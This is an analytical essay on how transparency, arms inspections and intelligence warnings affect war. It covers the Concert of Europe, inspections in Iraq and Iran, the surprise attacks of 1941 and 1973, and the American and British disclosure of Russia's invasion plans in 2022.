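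In the first crisis Prussia claimed Saxony with Russia's support, and people in Vienna began to talk of war. On 3 January 1815 Austria, Britain and France signed a secret alliance against Prussia and Russia. Lord Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary, revealed it to Tsar Alexander the next day, and Russia made Prussia back down. The disclosure worked as a threat rather than as reassurance. Lindley thinks news could not have travelled so fast before the great powers began meeting in one place. He finds that transparency helped to end two of the five crises peacefully and led to peaceful standoffs in two others, although at several points it first raised the risk of war.

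The peacekeepers had mixed results. In Cyprus, the rules let each side repair its fortifications along the buffer zone but not improve them. When one side began building, the other often feared the worst, and in several incidents the UN's reports failed to reassure it. The peacekeepers did better when they used what they knew to press troublemakers into backing down. Lindley found that the inspectors on the Golan Heights, between Israel and Syria, had inadequate staffing, procedures and equipment. The two armies also already knew a lot about each other, so the inspectors could add little, much as Open Skies added little to what the United States already knew.

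The clearest successes Lindley found were in Namibia and Cambodia, where the UN was organising elections and most people had few sources of news. Some Cambodians believed that the pencils in the polling stations contained radio beacons that would reveal their votes to satellites, so UN broadcasts assured them that the ballot was secret. Turnout was 90 per cent in Cambodia and 96 per cent in Namibia, but it might have been high without the broadcasts. An election within one country is also a poor guide to how two hostile armies will react to information. A closer comparison for war between states is the Concert of Europe, where transparency helped mainly by making threats clearer.

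### Why inspections are so rare

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that governments seldom agree on arms limits because inspections can reveal too much. Inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal what an attacker needs to know.

A simplified version of their model uses the numbers from earlier. A and B dispute a prize worth 100, war would cost each of them 10, and A has a 60 per cent chance of winning. B can spend 10 on weapons that would cut A's chance to 40 per cent. Once armed, B could get 50 by fighting, or 40 after paying for the weapons, so it will not agree to stay unarmed for less than 40. A can get 50 by fighting before B arms, so it will not accept less than 50. That leaves 10 to share, which is the amount B saves by not arming. A deal is possible if inspectors can assure A that B is keeping to it.

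But suppose the inspectors also locate B's air defences, which raises A's chance of winning to 75 per cent. Fighting is now worth 65 to A, and B still wants at least 40, so no division of 100 satisfies both. Lighter inspections that kept A's chance at 70 per cent or less would be safe enough for B, but useless if they let B arm unnoticed.

Coe and Vaynman's most detailed example is Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors searched the country for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. Iraq had suspended these programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites belonging to the Special Security Office. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam.

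Saddam's fears were reasonable, because the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving the inspectors what they wanted would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was still hiding weapons.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. That seems too confident. Inspectors returned in November 2002 and Iraq let them into its palaces, yet the United States invaded four months later. Years of obstruction may have made Iraqi cooperation hard to believe by then, but many in Washington also wanted Saddam gone whatever the inspectors found.

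Governments may also want to hide their weakness from friends. Between the world wars, the great powers were able to limit battleships without inspections because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it in the shipyard. They failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspectors. British officials opposed inspections partly because Britain's stocks of war material had become dangerously low. They feared inspections would show France that Britain could not keep its promise to help defend it against Germany.

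Even the United States, the open side in the Cold War, worried about what inspectors would learn. The CIA observed in a 1951 report that stricter inspections would make it harder for the Soviets to hide weapons but would reveal more American secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, and later decided that it could not accept its own proposal. The negotiators eventually agreed on narrower inspections. At a missile factory, for example, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

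The resulting Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is Coe and Vaynman's best evidence that careful design can ease the trade-off. But Soviet politics had also changed. Gorbachev's government had concluded that its generals opposed inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence, so it is hard to know whether Moscow would have accepted inspections with the same sensor in 1981.

Coe and Vaynman also use the trade-off to explain the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which inspectors closely monitored reactors and centrifuge plants but not the military bases where Iran was reported to have tested explosives. Visits to those bases could have given the United States targets for a future war. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities, including plants that international inspectors had monitored for years. SIPRI (2026) reports that the attacks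 ended continuous monitoring. The attackers already knew where the main plants were, so the inspections may have added little to their target lists. Still, accepting inspections did not protect the plants, and other governments will remember that when asked to accept inspections themselves.

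## Why do attacks surprise governments that were warned?

Satellites and inspectors can make a surprise attack harder only if the government under threat believes the evidence and acts in time. In June 1941 the Soviet Union had dozens of reports that Germany was about to invade. In October 1973 Israel had aerial photographs, intercepted messages and a spy close to Egypt's president. In both cases, most of the defending soldiers were still out of position or at home when the attack came.

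### Signals and noise

Studies of this question usually start with the Japanese attack on the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on 7 December 1941, which Roberta Wohlstetter examined in *Pearl Harbor* (1962). American codebreakers could read Japan's top-secret diplomatic messages, so Washington could usually predict what Japanese diplomats would do next, but none of those messages named Hawaii as a target.

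Wohlstetter explains the surprise by distinguishing signals from noise. Signals are evidence of the attack that is coming, and noise is all the other information analysts receive, including good evidence of other dangers. In September 1941, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report which part of Pearl Harbor each warship was in. In hindsight this looks like preparation for an air raid, but Japanese consuls were also reporting on ships in Manila, Panama and Seattle. History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* lists Siberia, the Panama Canal and the Philippines among the other possible targets. Japan did attack the Philippines a few hours after Hawaii, so some of the noise was correct information about another part of the same war.

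Earlier false alarms had also made American officers less watchful, and planners found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win. On 27 November Washington warned its commanders in Hawaii that war might be days away, but the navy's message named only places in South-East Asia as likely targets. To guard against sabotage, the army commander in Hawaii had his aircraft parked close together where guards could watch them, which made them easy to bomb.

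In the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling worried less about a lack of skill in reading signals than about "a poverty of expectations", a fixation on a few familiar dangers. Better codebreaking can reduce the noise, but it does little to help an officer who is looking only for saboteurs notice other threats.

### The Soviet Union, June 1941

On 22 June 1941, some three million German troops attacked the Soviet Union on a front of nearly 2,000 miles (Mallinson 2021). The CIA historian Donald Steury (2006), reviewing David Murphy's *What Stalin Knew*, cites a count of 87 separate, credible warnings over the preceding year or so. Soviet agents had watched German divisions move east, and the British and American governments had also sent warnings. On 17 June the head of state security forwarded a report from an agent in the German air ministry that preparations for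 the attack were complete and it could come at any time. Stalin wrote an obscene reply on the report, calling the agent a disinformer.

Stalin saw the most important evidence himself, but the men who prepared it had learned what he wanted to read. Ivan Proskurov, who ran military intelligence until 1940, insisted on telling him the truth and was shot on Stalin's orders in 1941. His successor, Filipp Golikov, suppressed or altered reports that contradicted Stalin's views. In March 1941 Golikov sent Stalin a summary that included a fairly accurate outline of the German plan but concluded that talk of war that spring was probably British or German disinformation.

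When the warnings came, Stalin was already convinced that Hitler would not attack the Soviet Union until he had dealt with Britain. This belief had some basis, since Germany had already lost one war on two fronts. It also gave Stalin a reason to distrust the British, who would have gained enormously from a war between Germany and the Soviet Union. Steury points out that once Stalin suspected a plot to deceive him, he took any hint of an ulterior motive as confirmation. Further warnings could then make him more certain that he was right.

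The Germans could not hide such a large army in the east, so they gave reasons for it that sounded harmless to the Soviet Union. Murphy prints two letters, whose authenticity some historians may doubt, in which Hitler told Stalin that the troops were there to escape British bombing and to conceal preparations for invading England. The Germans also encouraged rumours that Hitler would make demands before he attacked, so Stalin expected an ultimatum and time to bargain.

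The evidence was less clear than the count of 87 implies. Steury thinks Murphy accepts too many reports as warnings, including some about troop movements in July 1940 that may have had nothing to do with an invasion. Some good sources had also named dates in May, which passed without an invasion because Hitler had postponed it.

As a precaution, Stalin called up about 800,000 reservists that spring under the cover of training and began moving armies west. But he let German aircraft photograph Soviet territory and forbade anything that Berlin might call a provocation. Late on 21 June his generals persuaded him to send an alert, but it told the troops not to respond to provocations. It went out after midnight, and many units had not received it when the Germans attacked about three hours later. According to Mallinson, Stalin at first insisted that German generals must be acting without Hitler,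 and hours passed before he ordered a general counter-attack. The Germans encircled hundreds of thousands of Soviet soldiers and destroyed much of the Soviet air force on the ground.

If Stalin had believed his agents, he could have saved many of those soldiers, but he probably couldn't have prevented the war. Hitler told Finland's Marshal Mannerheim in 1942 that he had invaded with no idea how many tanks the Soviets had, and that he would have invaded even if he had known.

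### Israel, October 1973

Israel depended on warning more than most countries because reservists made up three quarters of its army and took about 24 hours to mobilise. On 6 October 1973, the Jewish fast day of Yom Kippur, Egypt attacked across the Suez Canal and Syria attacked the Golan Heights, both to regain land Israel had captured in 1967. Most reservists were at home or in synagogue.

An official inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the chief justice, blamed a set of assumptions that Israelis came to call the "conception". According to CIE's *1973 Agranat Commission* (2010), Military Intelligence believed that Egypt would not start a war until it could strike deep inside Israel from the air, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. These beliefs rested on reliable reports of Egyptian thinking. But in 1972 President Sadat settled on a smaller war that did not require new bombers. His army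 would seize a strip about ten kilometres deep, protected by anti-aircraft missiles, and he would use the shock to restart negotiations. Israeli analysts continued to assume that Egypt would wait until it had the bombers.

| When | What Israel learned | What Israel did |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September | King Hussein of Jordan secretly warned Golda Meir, the prime minister, that Syria was ready for war | Analysts discounted the warning |
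| 4–5 October | Soviet advisers' families were leaving Egypt and Syria | The army went on high alert and sent more tanks to the Golan, but called up no reserves |
| 5 October, 4:45 p.m. | A message explained that the Soviets were leaving because Egypt and Syria intended to attack | Military Intelligence held it back for more than ten hours |
| 6 October, about 4 a.m. | A spy warned that the attack would come that day, towards evening | Ministers and generals met at 8:05 |
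| 6 October, about 9 a.m. | | Mobilisation began |
| 6 October, about 2 p.m. | Egypt and Syria attacked | The first reservists were just reaching their bases |

Eli Zeira, the head of Military Intelligence, decided much of what the government saw. Gross describes in *Declassified* how a duty officer was told that Zeira wanted the message about the Soviet departures held back. Zeira later said he did not remember giving the order. Officers in the navy and the Northern Command had concluded that war was near, but their assessments did not reach senior leaders. The Americans did not offer an independent check either. Cohen and Davis (2012) find in *Excessive Reliance on Deterrence Theory* that Washington also assumed Israel's superiority would deter an attack, and the CIA had relied mostly on Israeli estimates.

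Egypt disguised its build-up as an annual exercise. Israeli analysts knew that the Soviet Union had invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968 under cover of a supposed exercise, but Egypt had held such exercises for years without attacking. The analysts attributed Syria's build-up to fear of Israel, which had shot down 12 Syrian aircraft on 13 September. The Algemeiner's *Golda Meir* cites an Israeli army investigation which found that Egypt and Syria had fed Israel a glut of false reports about how frightened they were.

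The warning that finally moved the government to act came from Ashraf Marwan, a confidant of Sadat and son-in-law of the previous Egyptian president. According to the telegram in Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior*, he told the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that the chance of an attack on 6 October was "99 percent". Marwan also suggested that Israel might prevent the attack by announcing on the radio and in the press that it knew the plan. At 10:15 on the morning of 6 October, less than four hours before the attack, Meir told the American ambassador that Egypt and Syria should realise that Israel knew.

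Zeira doubted that Sadat would attack even after Marwan's report. David Elazar, the chief of staff, wanted to call up 200,000 reservists and bomb Syria first. Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, wanted to call up only 50,000 to 60,000, because a general call-up would look as though Israel was starting a war. Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* records that Meir backed Elazar on the reserves but rejected the air strike, because Israel would need American help and must not look like the aggressor. On the Golan, 177 Israeli tanks then faced about 1,400 Syrian ones.

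Elazar had reinforced the front the day before, despite Zeira's estimate. Shmuel Even argues in INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* that Elazar and Dayan still underestimated the risk that the regular army could not hold out until the reserves arrived. They thought they could tolerate a late warning partly because they had misjudged the military balance.

### Did the spies fail or the people they reported to?

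In *Surprise Attack* (1982), the political scientist Richard Betts argues that surprise attacks succeed because political leaders disbelieve the warnings their intelligence services give them. Leaders who accept that an attack is possible may still put off responding because a response is expensive or might provoke the enemy. Early researchers had instead blamed surprise attacks on too little information, according to INSS (2025), an Israeli research institute.

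Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that reorganising intelligence services would not solve the problem, because evidence and people's judgements are ambiguous and reforms become less effective over time. For instance, a rule that makes analysts quicker to warn will also produce more false warnings.

His argument fits 1941 well but 1973 less so, because the politicians were often less confident than the intelligence chief. In December 1972, when reports suggested that Egypt might reopen hostilities, Zeira put the chance of an attempt to cross the canal at "close to zero". Meir answered, according to the Israel State Archives' *December 1972*, "It isn't logical, it shouldn't happen, but it might". The Agranat Commission mainly blamed the soldiers and cleared both Meir and Dayan, but public anger still drove both from office.

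Part of Israel's intelligence collection also failed. Israel had planted secret listening devices in Egypt, known as the "special means", and its leaders counted on them to warn of a surprise attack. But Zeira feared that the Egyptians would find them, and Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening* reports that from June 1973 the devices were on only intermittently. Uri Bar-Joseph's *The “Special Means of Collection”* (2013) calls a misunderstanding among Israel's leaders about whether the devices were working the "missing link" in the failure. The leaders were reassured when they heard nothing from the devices, which were mostly switched off. Zeira had kept them off because he thought war unlikely, so that belief limited the intelligence Israel collected.

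Copple (2024) argues in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* that Israel in 1973 and the United States before Pearl Harbor made a related mistake by planning on a warning that left no room for doubt. The clearest evidence of an attack tends to arrive last. Israel got its clearest evidence ten hours before the war began, but it needed 24 hours' warning.

### The price of a false alarm

Some disbelief is reasonable, because when attacks are rare, even good warning signs are usually not followed by one. Suppose an attack comes in 1 month in 200, and that warning signs such as troop movements appear before 90 per cent of attacks but also in 10 per cent of quiet months. In 2,000 months there will be 10 attacks, 9 of them with warning signs, and 1,990 quiet months, 199 of them with signs. Only 9 of the 208 months with signs, about 4 per cent, include an attack. An attack is almost nine times as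 likely in those months as in an average month, but an official who sees the signs and expects no attack will still be right 199 times out of 208.

Zeira later made a similar point by imagining two parrots, one that predicts war every day and one that predicts peace. He asked which you would believe after thousands of peaceful days. The parrot that predicts peace would have the better record, but it would also predict peace on the morning of an attack. Zeira's own record looked good in October 1973 because no war had followed the alarms of December 1972 or spring 1973.

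Even a 4 per cent chance of war may justify mobilising. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Yom Kippur War*, Israel Tal, the deputy chief of staff, told Elazar that if Tal was wrong, Israel would have wasted money and spoiled a holiday, but if Elazar was wrong, it would face disaster. With the figures above, mobilising is worthwhile whenever it would prevent losses more than 23 times its cost. Israel lost more than 2,500 soldiers in the war, so Tal was surely right to favour mobilising that week.

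A government following Tal's rule would mobilise about once every ten months and would be wrong 22 times for each time it was right. Each call-up takes workers from their jobs and may look to neighbouring states like preparation for an attack.

In the spring of 1973, reports indicated that Egypt would attack Israel in mid-May. Elazar and Dayan prepared the Israeli army for war in an alert named Blue-White, although Zeira thought an attack unlikely. Egypt did not attack. Small Wars Journal's *The Negative and the Print* (2026) argues that the alert cost millions, embarrassed the government and made later warnings less credible. By October it was very hard to propose a second mobilisation.

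The money spent on Blue-White brought some benefit. *Strategic Surprise—Always?* (Azar Gat, INSS, 2024) credits the alert with moving an armoured brigade closer to the Golan, where it helped to stop the Syrians in October. It is also hard to know which alarms were false. After the December 1972 scare, Israel learned that Sadat had postponed a real plan to open fire. An alert that persuades an enemy to wait looks like a mistake afterwards, and the officials who were right lose credibility.

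Governments can also overreact to later threats after being surprised. In the Small Wars Journal article, the retired Greek air force general Konstantinos Nizamis argues that the shock of 1973 led Israel to exaggerate later threats and contributed to the American and Israeli attack on Iran in February 2026. A single cause is hard to trace across fifty years, and Nizamis calls his findings about 2026 provisional. But there is a trade-off, since a government that acts on weaker evidence will suffer fewer surprises and may start more unnecessary wars.

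### Have surprise attacks become rarer?

Governments now have far better sensors than Stalin or Meir had, but Gat's evidence seems to count against the idea that this has made large surprise attacks rare. He lists 13 twentieth-century attempts to achieve surprise at the start of a war, from Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, and finds that every one succeeded.

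A perfect record is less impressive if attackers who lose the element of surprise tend to call off the war. Gat considers the possibility that they wait for a better moment, and still finds the record astonishing. But his list would not include attacks that a government abandoned. It also leaves out Pakistan's air strikes on Indian airfields in December 1971, which did little damage because India had expected them and sheltered its aircraft. Gat could reply that the war had already begun, since Indian troops were fighting in East Pakistan.

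The dates of the attacks slightly support the view that better intelligence reduces war. Seven of the attacks occurred in the 27 years from 1950 to 1976, before American satellites began sending pictures electronically, and three in the 24 years from 1977 to 2000. But a gap at least this large would occur by chance more than one time in five if the underlying rate of attacks had stayed the same, and wars between states may have become rarer for other reasons.

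Before Iraq invaded Kuwait, American satellites showed the Iraqi army massing on the border, but the American and Kuwaiti governments both thought Saddam Hussein was bluffing to win a disputed oilfield. In 2022 the United States foresaw Russia's invasion of Ukraine, while many people in Kyiv and other European capitals did not believe it would happen. The Modern War Institute's *Surprise, Surprise* counts Israel's strikes in June 2025 as a surprise to Iran. Air strikes need much less visible preparation than an invasion, so satellites give less warning of them.

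Records of cancelled attacks would also help here, as would evidence that surprise has become less common among the wars that still happen, or that states with good intelligence are surprised less often than similar states without it. Early and Gartzke's satellite study did not separate surprise attacks from other serious disputes.

The Hamas attack on Israel of 7 October 2023 was not a war between states, but the failure was similar. Hamas had rehearsed a mass border crossing openly, even on television, and Israeli analysts took this for routine training. Early reports that Israel had received no warnings proved unreliable, according to the Combating Terrorism Center. The unit that Military Intelligence set up after 1973 to challenge accepted estimates still existed in 2023 and did not prevent the surprise, which supports Betts's doubts about reform. But Israel also lacked a source like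 Marwan. Gat notes that it had no informer among the thousands of fighters who spent the night before the attack preparing.

### Which information would help?

A government most needs evidence that it would not see if the enemy were only exercising or bluffing. Seeing more of the same preparations would help little. In the earlier example, if the signs appeared before every attack instead of 90 per cent of them, they would still indicate only a 5 per cent chance of war. If they still appeared before 90 per cent of attacks, but in 1 per cent of quiet months instead of 10, they would indicate a 31 per cent chance.

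A spy near the top can provide this. Suppose a spy warns of half of all attacks and raises a false alarm in only 1 quiet month in 1,000. A warning would then mean about a 72 per cent chance of war, but the other half of attacks would come without one. The spy may also have very little time to learn the secret. By Marwan's account, Sadat chose the date on 25 September and did not tell even his war minister until 2 October.

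Photographs of an enemy's forces let a government take modest precautions without first deciding what the enemy intends. In the days before the war, Israel raised the number of its tanks on the Golan from 77 to 177 because of what it could see across the border, even though Zeira still thought war was unlikely. Gat believes those tanks helped save the Heights.

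## What did publishing Russia's invasion plans achieve in 2022?

On the day the 1973 war began, Ashraf Marwan suggested that Israel might prevent the attack by announcing that it knew the plan. Israel had only hours to try this, while the American and British governments had months to try it with Russia. From November 2021 they privately told Moscow, Kyiv and their NATO allies that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine, and they published more and more of what they knew. Russia invaded anyway, on 24 February 2022. But the two governments had also hoped to deny Russia a pretext, unite the allies and prepare Ukraine, and they had more success with some of these aims than with deterrence.

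### From private warnings to public ones

Russian troops first gathered near Ukraine in the spring of 2021. American intelligence suggested that President Putin might use a speech on 21 April to make the case for military action, so President Biden called him a week earlier, asked him to pull back and proposed a summit. The speech was mild, and the next day the Russian army announced that its exercises were over. Although the warning seemed to have worked, some CIA analysts now think Putin had probably decided on war in the first half of 2020, according to Taipei Times' *THE PHONE CALL* (2026), which draws on more than 100 interviews.

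A second build-up began in September. As Jones recounts in *Out of the Shadows* (2026), a study for the US Army War College, Biden's advisers told him in mid-October that Russia was planning to attack on several fronts and seize Kyiv. Their evidence came from satellite pictures, intercepted communications and human sources. None of the intercepted military messages mentioned an invasion, though some concerned actions that made little sense without one. Even in December, the Americans had no solid evidence that Putin had decided to carry out the plan.

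In early November Biden sent William Burns, the director of the CIA, to Moscow. Putin would speak to him only by telephone. Putin ignored Burns's warning and complained about an American warship whose missiles could reach him within minutes. Burns also told Nikolai Patrushev, a close adviser to Putin, that Washington knew of the plans. Massicot (2023) writes that Patrushev said nothing about an invasion, and that Burns took his stare to mean the Russian army could achieve what it wanted. When Biden asked whether Putin was going to invade, Burns said yes.

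On 7 December, after the public campaign had begun, Biden warned Putin directly that an invasion would bring severe sanctions and more help for Ukraine. Putin "claimed innocence", according to the extract from Biden's memoir in Parry's *Biden Reveals Private Warning to Putin Before Russia’s Ukraine Invasion* (2026).

| When | What officials said privately | What they published |
|---|---|---|
| Late October 2021 | The CIA and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, sent memos to Kyiv; Biden briefed the British, French, German and Italian leaders | |
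| Mid-November | Avril Haines, the US director of national intelligence, briefed NATO | Ukraine's own military intelligence released a map of possible attack routes |
| 3 December | | The Washington Post printed a leaked American estimate that up to 175,000 troops could attack early in 2022 |
| 12–14 January 2022 | Burns told President Zelensky that Russia meant to seize Hostomel airport, near Kyiv, and install a friendly government | The Pentagon said Russian operatives were ready to fake a Ukrainian attack |
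| Late January | | Washington named four Ukrainians it accused of working for Russia; London described a plan for a puppet government |
| 3 February | Washington shared the details with allies | The State Department described a planned fake video of Ukrainian atrocities |
| 11 February | | The White House told Americans to leave Ukraine because an attack could come any day |
| 22 February | Ukraine's foreign minister learned which Russian units would attack and where | |

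### Clearing secrets for release

A White House team sent intelligence agencies the classified material it wanted to make public, and officers there decided how much they could release without revealing how they had obtained it. Britain set up a similar process after its Joint Intelligence Committee judged an invasion highly likely. Dylan and Maguire (2022), in *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War*, cite a British insider who saw highly classified material on his desk one day and in public the next. On 22 February, American officials cleared their final warning to Ukraine in 15 minutes.

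Even when a government removes the source's name, the target can still work out who or what could have given the secret away. In 1927 the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, quoted decrypted Soviet telegrams in Parliament to justify breaking off relations with Moscow. The Soviets changed their codes, and Dylan and Maguire report that for the next two decades Britain could read far less of the most secret Soviet diplomatic traffic. Governments seldom admit such losses, so it is hard to know how much the 2022 disclosures damaged intelligence collection.

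When governments remove the sources from intelligence before publishing it, they also remove the evidence for their claims. After the State Department's spokesman described the fake video, a reporter asked for the declassified evidence. The spokesman replied that he had just delivered it, and the reporter told him that he had only made allegations. People outside government could check the claims about Russian troops against commercial satellite pictures, but they had no way to check the claims about Russian plots.

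### Did Russia lose its pretext?

In 2014 Russian soldiers without insignia had taken Crimea while Moscow denied they were Russian. Senior American intelligence officials had stopped the White House from publishing what it knew. This time Biden's team wanted to describe each Russian story before Russia could tell it, a tactic that became known as "prebuttal".

Riemer (2022), in *Intelligence and the War in Ukraine*, writes that exposure seems to have made Russia cancel, or at least change, its secret operations to create a pretext for war and replace the government in Kyiv. His caution is justified, because an operation that never happened may have been only one of several ideas Russia was considering. Russia also kept inventing pretexts. According to Jones, in the last days before the invasion it blamed Ukraine for a car bombing in the east and claimed that Ukrainians were staging a radioactive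 incident.

The prebuttals probably made such stories harder to believe, at least in the West. Dylan and Maguire, Jones and Riemer all count this as a success. But the lack of a pretext that many Western governments would accept evidently did not stop Putin, who recognised two separatist republics in eastern Ukraine on 21 February and invaded three days later.

The tactic also depends on accurate forecasts. Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner (2024), in *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021*, point out that prebuttal worked because the forecasts came true. American officials had also suggested 16 February as the date of the attack, and when that day passed without one, Russia announced that it was withdrawing troops. RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal* notes that critics were by then ridiculing the warnings. If Putin had waited until the summer, the campaign might have looked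 like a repeat of the intelligence failure over Iraq.

### Why did Paris and Berlin doubt the warnings?

The French and Germans did not dispute that the Russian troops were there. Etienne de Poncins, then the French ambassador in Kyiv, said that his government had the same information about the troops but disagreed about what Putin was thinking. A British defence intelligence official recalled that the sceptics began by asking why Putin would invade, while the British asked why he wouldn't.

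The sceptics had a good military argument. A Western intelligence service had obtained Russian estimates that only 10 per cent of Ukrainians would resist. European analysts thought this far too low, but even 10 per cent meant about four million people, and Russia had gathered far too few soldiers to control them. Polish intelligence saw that the troops in Belarus, north of Kyiv, were mostly new recruits short of fuel and ammunition, and concluded they were a distraction. The head of the French armed forces later said his analysts had expected a conquest of Ukraine to have a "monstrous cost".

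Those who doubted that Putin would invade were right about how much an invasion would hurt Russia, but they wrongly assumed that he knew it too. The Americans and British correctly predicted that he would attack but wrongly expected him to win quickly.

The memory of Iraq also made the warnings less credible. Before invading Iraq in 2003, the American and British governments had published intelligence about weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have. One European foreign minister, who had believed the Americans then, reminded Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, of this and complained that Washington was again asking allies to take its word. Protecting sources made the problem worse, because an ally that cannot examine the evidence has to rely on the record of whoever presents it.

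John Foreman, then the British defence attaché in Moscow, called the reluctance to trust the warnings "definitely a legacy of Iraq". But Iraq was probably not the main reason for the disbelief. Poland, usually among the countries most suspicious of Russia, also doubted that a full-scale invasion was coming. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the Americans had held back nothing that would have changed the allies' minds. Iraq helps explain why the allies discounted American claims, but it is a weaker explanation for why they thought an invasion made no sense. Biden also blames Germany's dependence on Russian energy, and the French and German governments wanted to keep open the possibility of their own talks with Putin.

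### Did the campaign unite the allies?

After about a month of briefings, the doubters agreed to plan for an invasion they still thought unlikely. This may have been the most useful result of sharing intelligence privately, because governments could prepare sanctions without first agreeing on what Putin intended.

Dylan and Maguire argue that publishing the plans added pressure through parliaments and the press. Germany's new chancellor, Olaf Scholz, had wanted a fresh start with Moscow, but by mid-February he was warning of serious consequences and calling Russia's claims of genocide in eastern Ukraine "ridiculous". He still would not publicly threaten to cancel Nord Stream 2, a new gas pipeline from Russia, until Russia recognised the separatist republics, or promise Ukraine weapons until Russia invaded.

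Riemer considers the united front one of the West's biggest achievements in the crisis and gives the disclosures much of the credit. Gustafson and colleagues agree that the warning helped governments to prepare, but they find that American assessments had no immediate effect on the doubters. French military intelligence did not accept that an attack was coming until the evening before. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began, and special forces reportedly had to get him out.

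The invasion itself must have persuaded the allies more than the published intelligence did, since tanks driving towards a European capital would have united most of NATO even if nobody had predicted them. Publishing the plans probably made the response faster, because the allies had already discussed sanctions and heard Russia's excuses.

### Was Ukraine any better prepared?

Zelensky had more to lose than the allies, whether he believed the warnings or ignored them. He feared that talk of war would cause panic and wreck the economy, and suspected that Putin hoped to bring Ukraine down this way without sending in troops. Gustafson and colleagues cite an estimate that the war scare cost Ukraine more than $15 billion. In November 2021, Zelensky sent a senior security official to a European capital to say that the scare was fake and that Washington was using it to pressure Russia.

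According to Jones, Zelensky also reasoned that if the danger were so urgent, the Americans would already have sent more advanced weapons. His defence minister, Oleksiy Reznikov, asked for better weapons at the Pentagon that November and was refused. Reznikov compared Ukraine to a neighbour with three days to live, who gets pity but no expensive medicine. Sending more weapons would have been a costly signal of the kind that Fearon thought could make words believable. By withholding them out of pessimism about Ukraine's chances, Washington also lost a way to convince Kyiv.

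Ukraine did receive some help. An American team went to Kyiv in December to protect military and transport networks from hackers, and in January the United States approved a secure line between the Ukrainian army and US headquarters in Germany. Gustafson and colleagues say the warnings also strengthened the case in London for sending Ukraine anti-tank missiles, which proved very useful around Kyiv. They conclude that Ukraine entered the war forearmed.

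The Taipei Times calls the Ukrainian government "thoroughly unprepared" and reports that military and intelligence chiefs made limited preparations without telling Zelensky. The army's commander, Valery Zaluzhny, wanted to mobilise sooner, but political leaders held him back. Burns had told Zelensky about Hostomel six weeks before Russian airborne troops landed there, yet the army still expected the main attack in the east.

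The warnings therefore did more to help other countries arm Ukraine than to help its government prepare. Zelensky could have used a private warning without frightening investors, but the public warnings did some of the economic damage he feared. A government that publishes a warning to protect another country should take such damage into account.

### Why did exposure not deter Putin?

Disclosure can deter by ruining a plan that depends on secrecy, or by making it politically harder to go ahead, since it alerts the attacker's opponents and embarrasses the attacker. Both should work best against covert operations, because an agent is of little use once publicly named, while a tank column can still attack after everyone has seen it.

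Riemer doubts that the West was trying to deter the invasion. He argues that a government intending to fight for Ukraine would have saved its best sources for the war. By this reasoning, publishing the intelligence signalled to Putin that NATO would stay out. But the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, told Parliament in January that the releases were meant to help achieve "credible deterrence". Dylan and Maguire consider deterrence the campaign's most ambitious aim, but suggest that the main aim may have shifted later towards discrediting Russia's story.

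Jones reasonably says that disclosure alone could not have stopped Putin, especially once Biden had ruled out sending American troops. Gustafson and colleagues go too far when they say that releasing intelligence "can never" be part of a strategy to deter an assault. An attacker who needed surprise might well give up once its plans were public.

The best-supported explanation for Putin's decision to invade is that he expected an easy win. Some of his soldiers packed dress uniforms for a victory parade. Exposing the plan did not make it look less likely to succeed. American officials were also telling reporters that Kyiv could fall quickly, which if anything would have encouraged him.

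Putin may also have already accepted the consequences that Biden threatened. Burns and others believed that he was counting on Russia's financial reserves, Europe's need for Russian gas and distracted leaders in Berlin and Paris. This is an American interpretation of his thinking, but it fits well with the expectation of a short war. If Kyiv fell within days, the allies might argue about sanctions until it was too late for sanctions to matter.

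Suppose, using invented figures, that Putin valued control of Ukraine at 100, gave himself a 95 per cent chance of winning it and expected to lose 10 by fighting. An invasion would then have been worth 85 to him. Sanctions that took away another 25 would have reduced that to 60, which might still have been more than he could get by negotiating. Convincing him that his chance was only 50 per cent would have reduced the value of invading to 40 without any sanctions, but the Americans could not tell him his chance was that low because they did not believe it themselves.

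There is good evidence that Putin did not see exposure as an obstacle. About a week before the invasion, Britain's defence ministry published a map of Russia's likely routes of attack. According to Gustafson and colleagues, the map proved correct, so its publication evidently did not make him change the routes.

Publicity might instead have pushed Putin into war, and Dylan and Maguire ask whether he could still have backed down without losing face. Riemer argues that if Putin had been bluffing, he could have demanded concessions in return for pulling back, because the West had just told the world that his threat was real. If he was already determined to invade, publicity made little difference. Riemer's argument is persuasive, though it assumes that the concessions on offer would have been enough. According to BBC's *Ukraine*, someone directly involved said Putin felt that his window of opportunity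 was closing. That is the reasoning behind preventive war, and showing such a leader that his plans are known does not make waiting more attractive to him.

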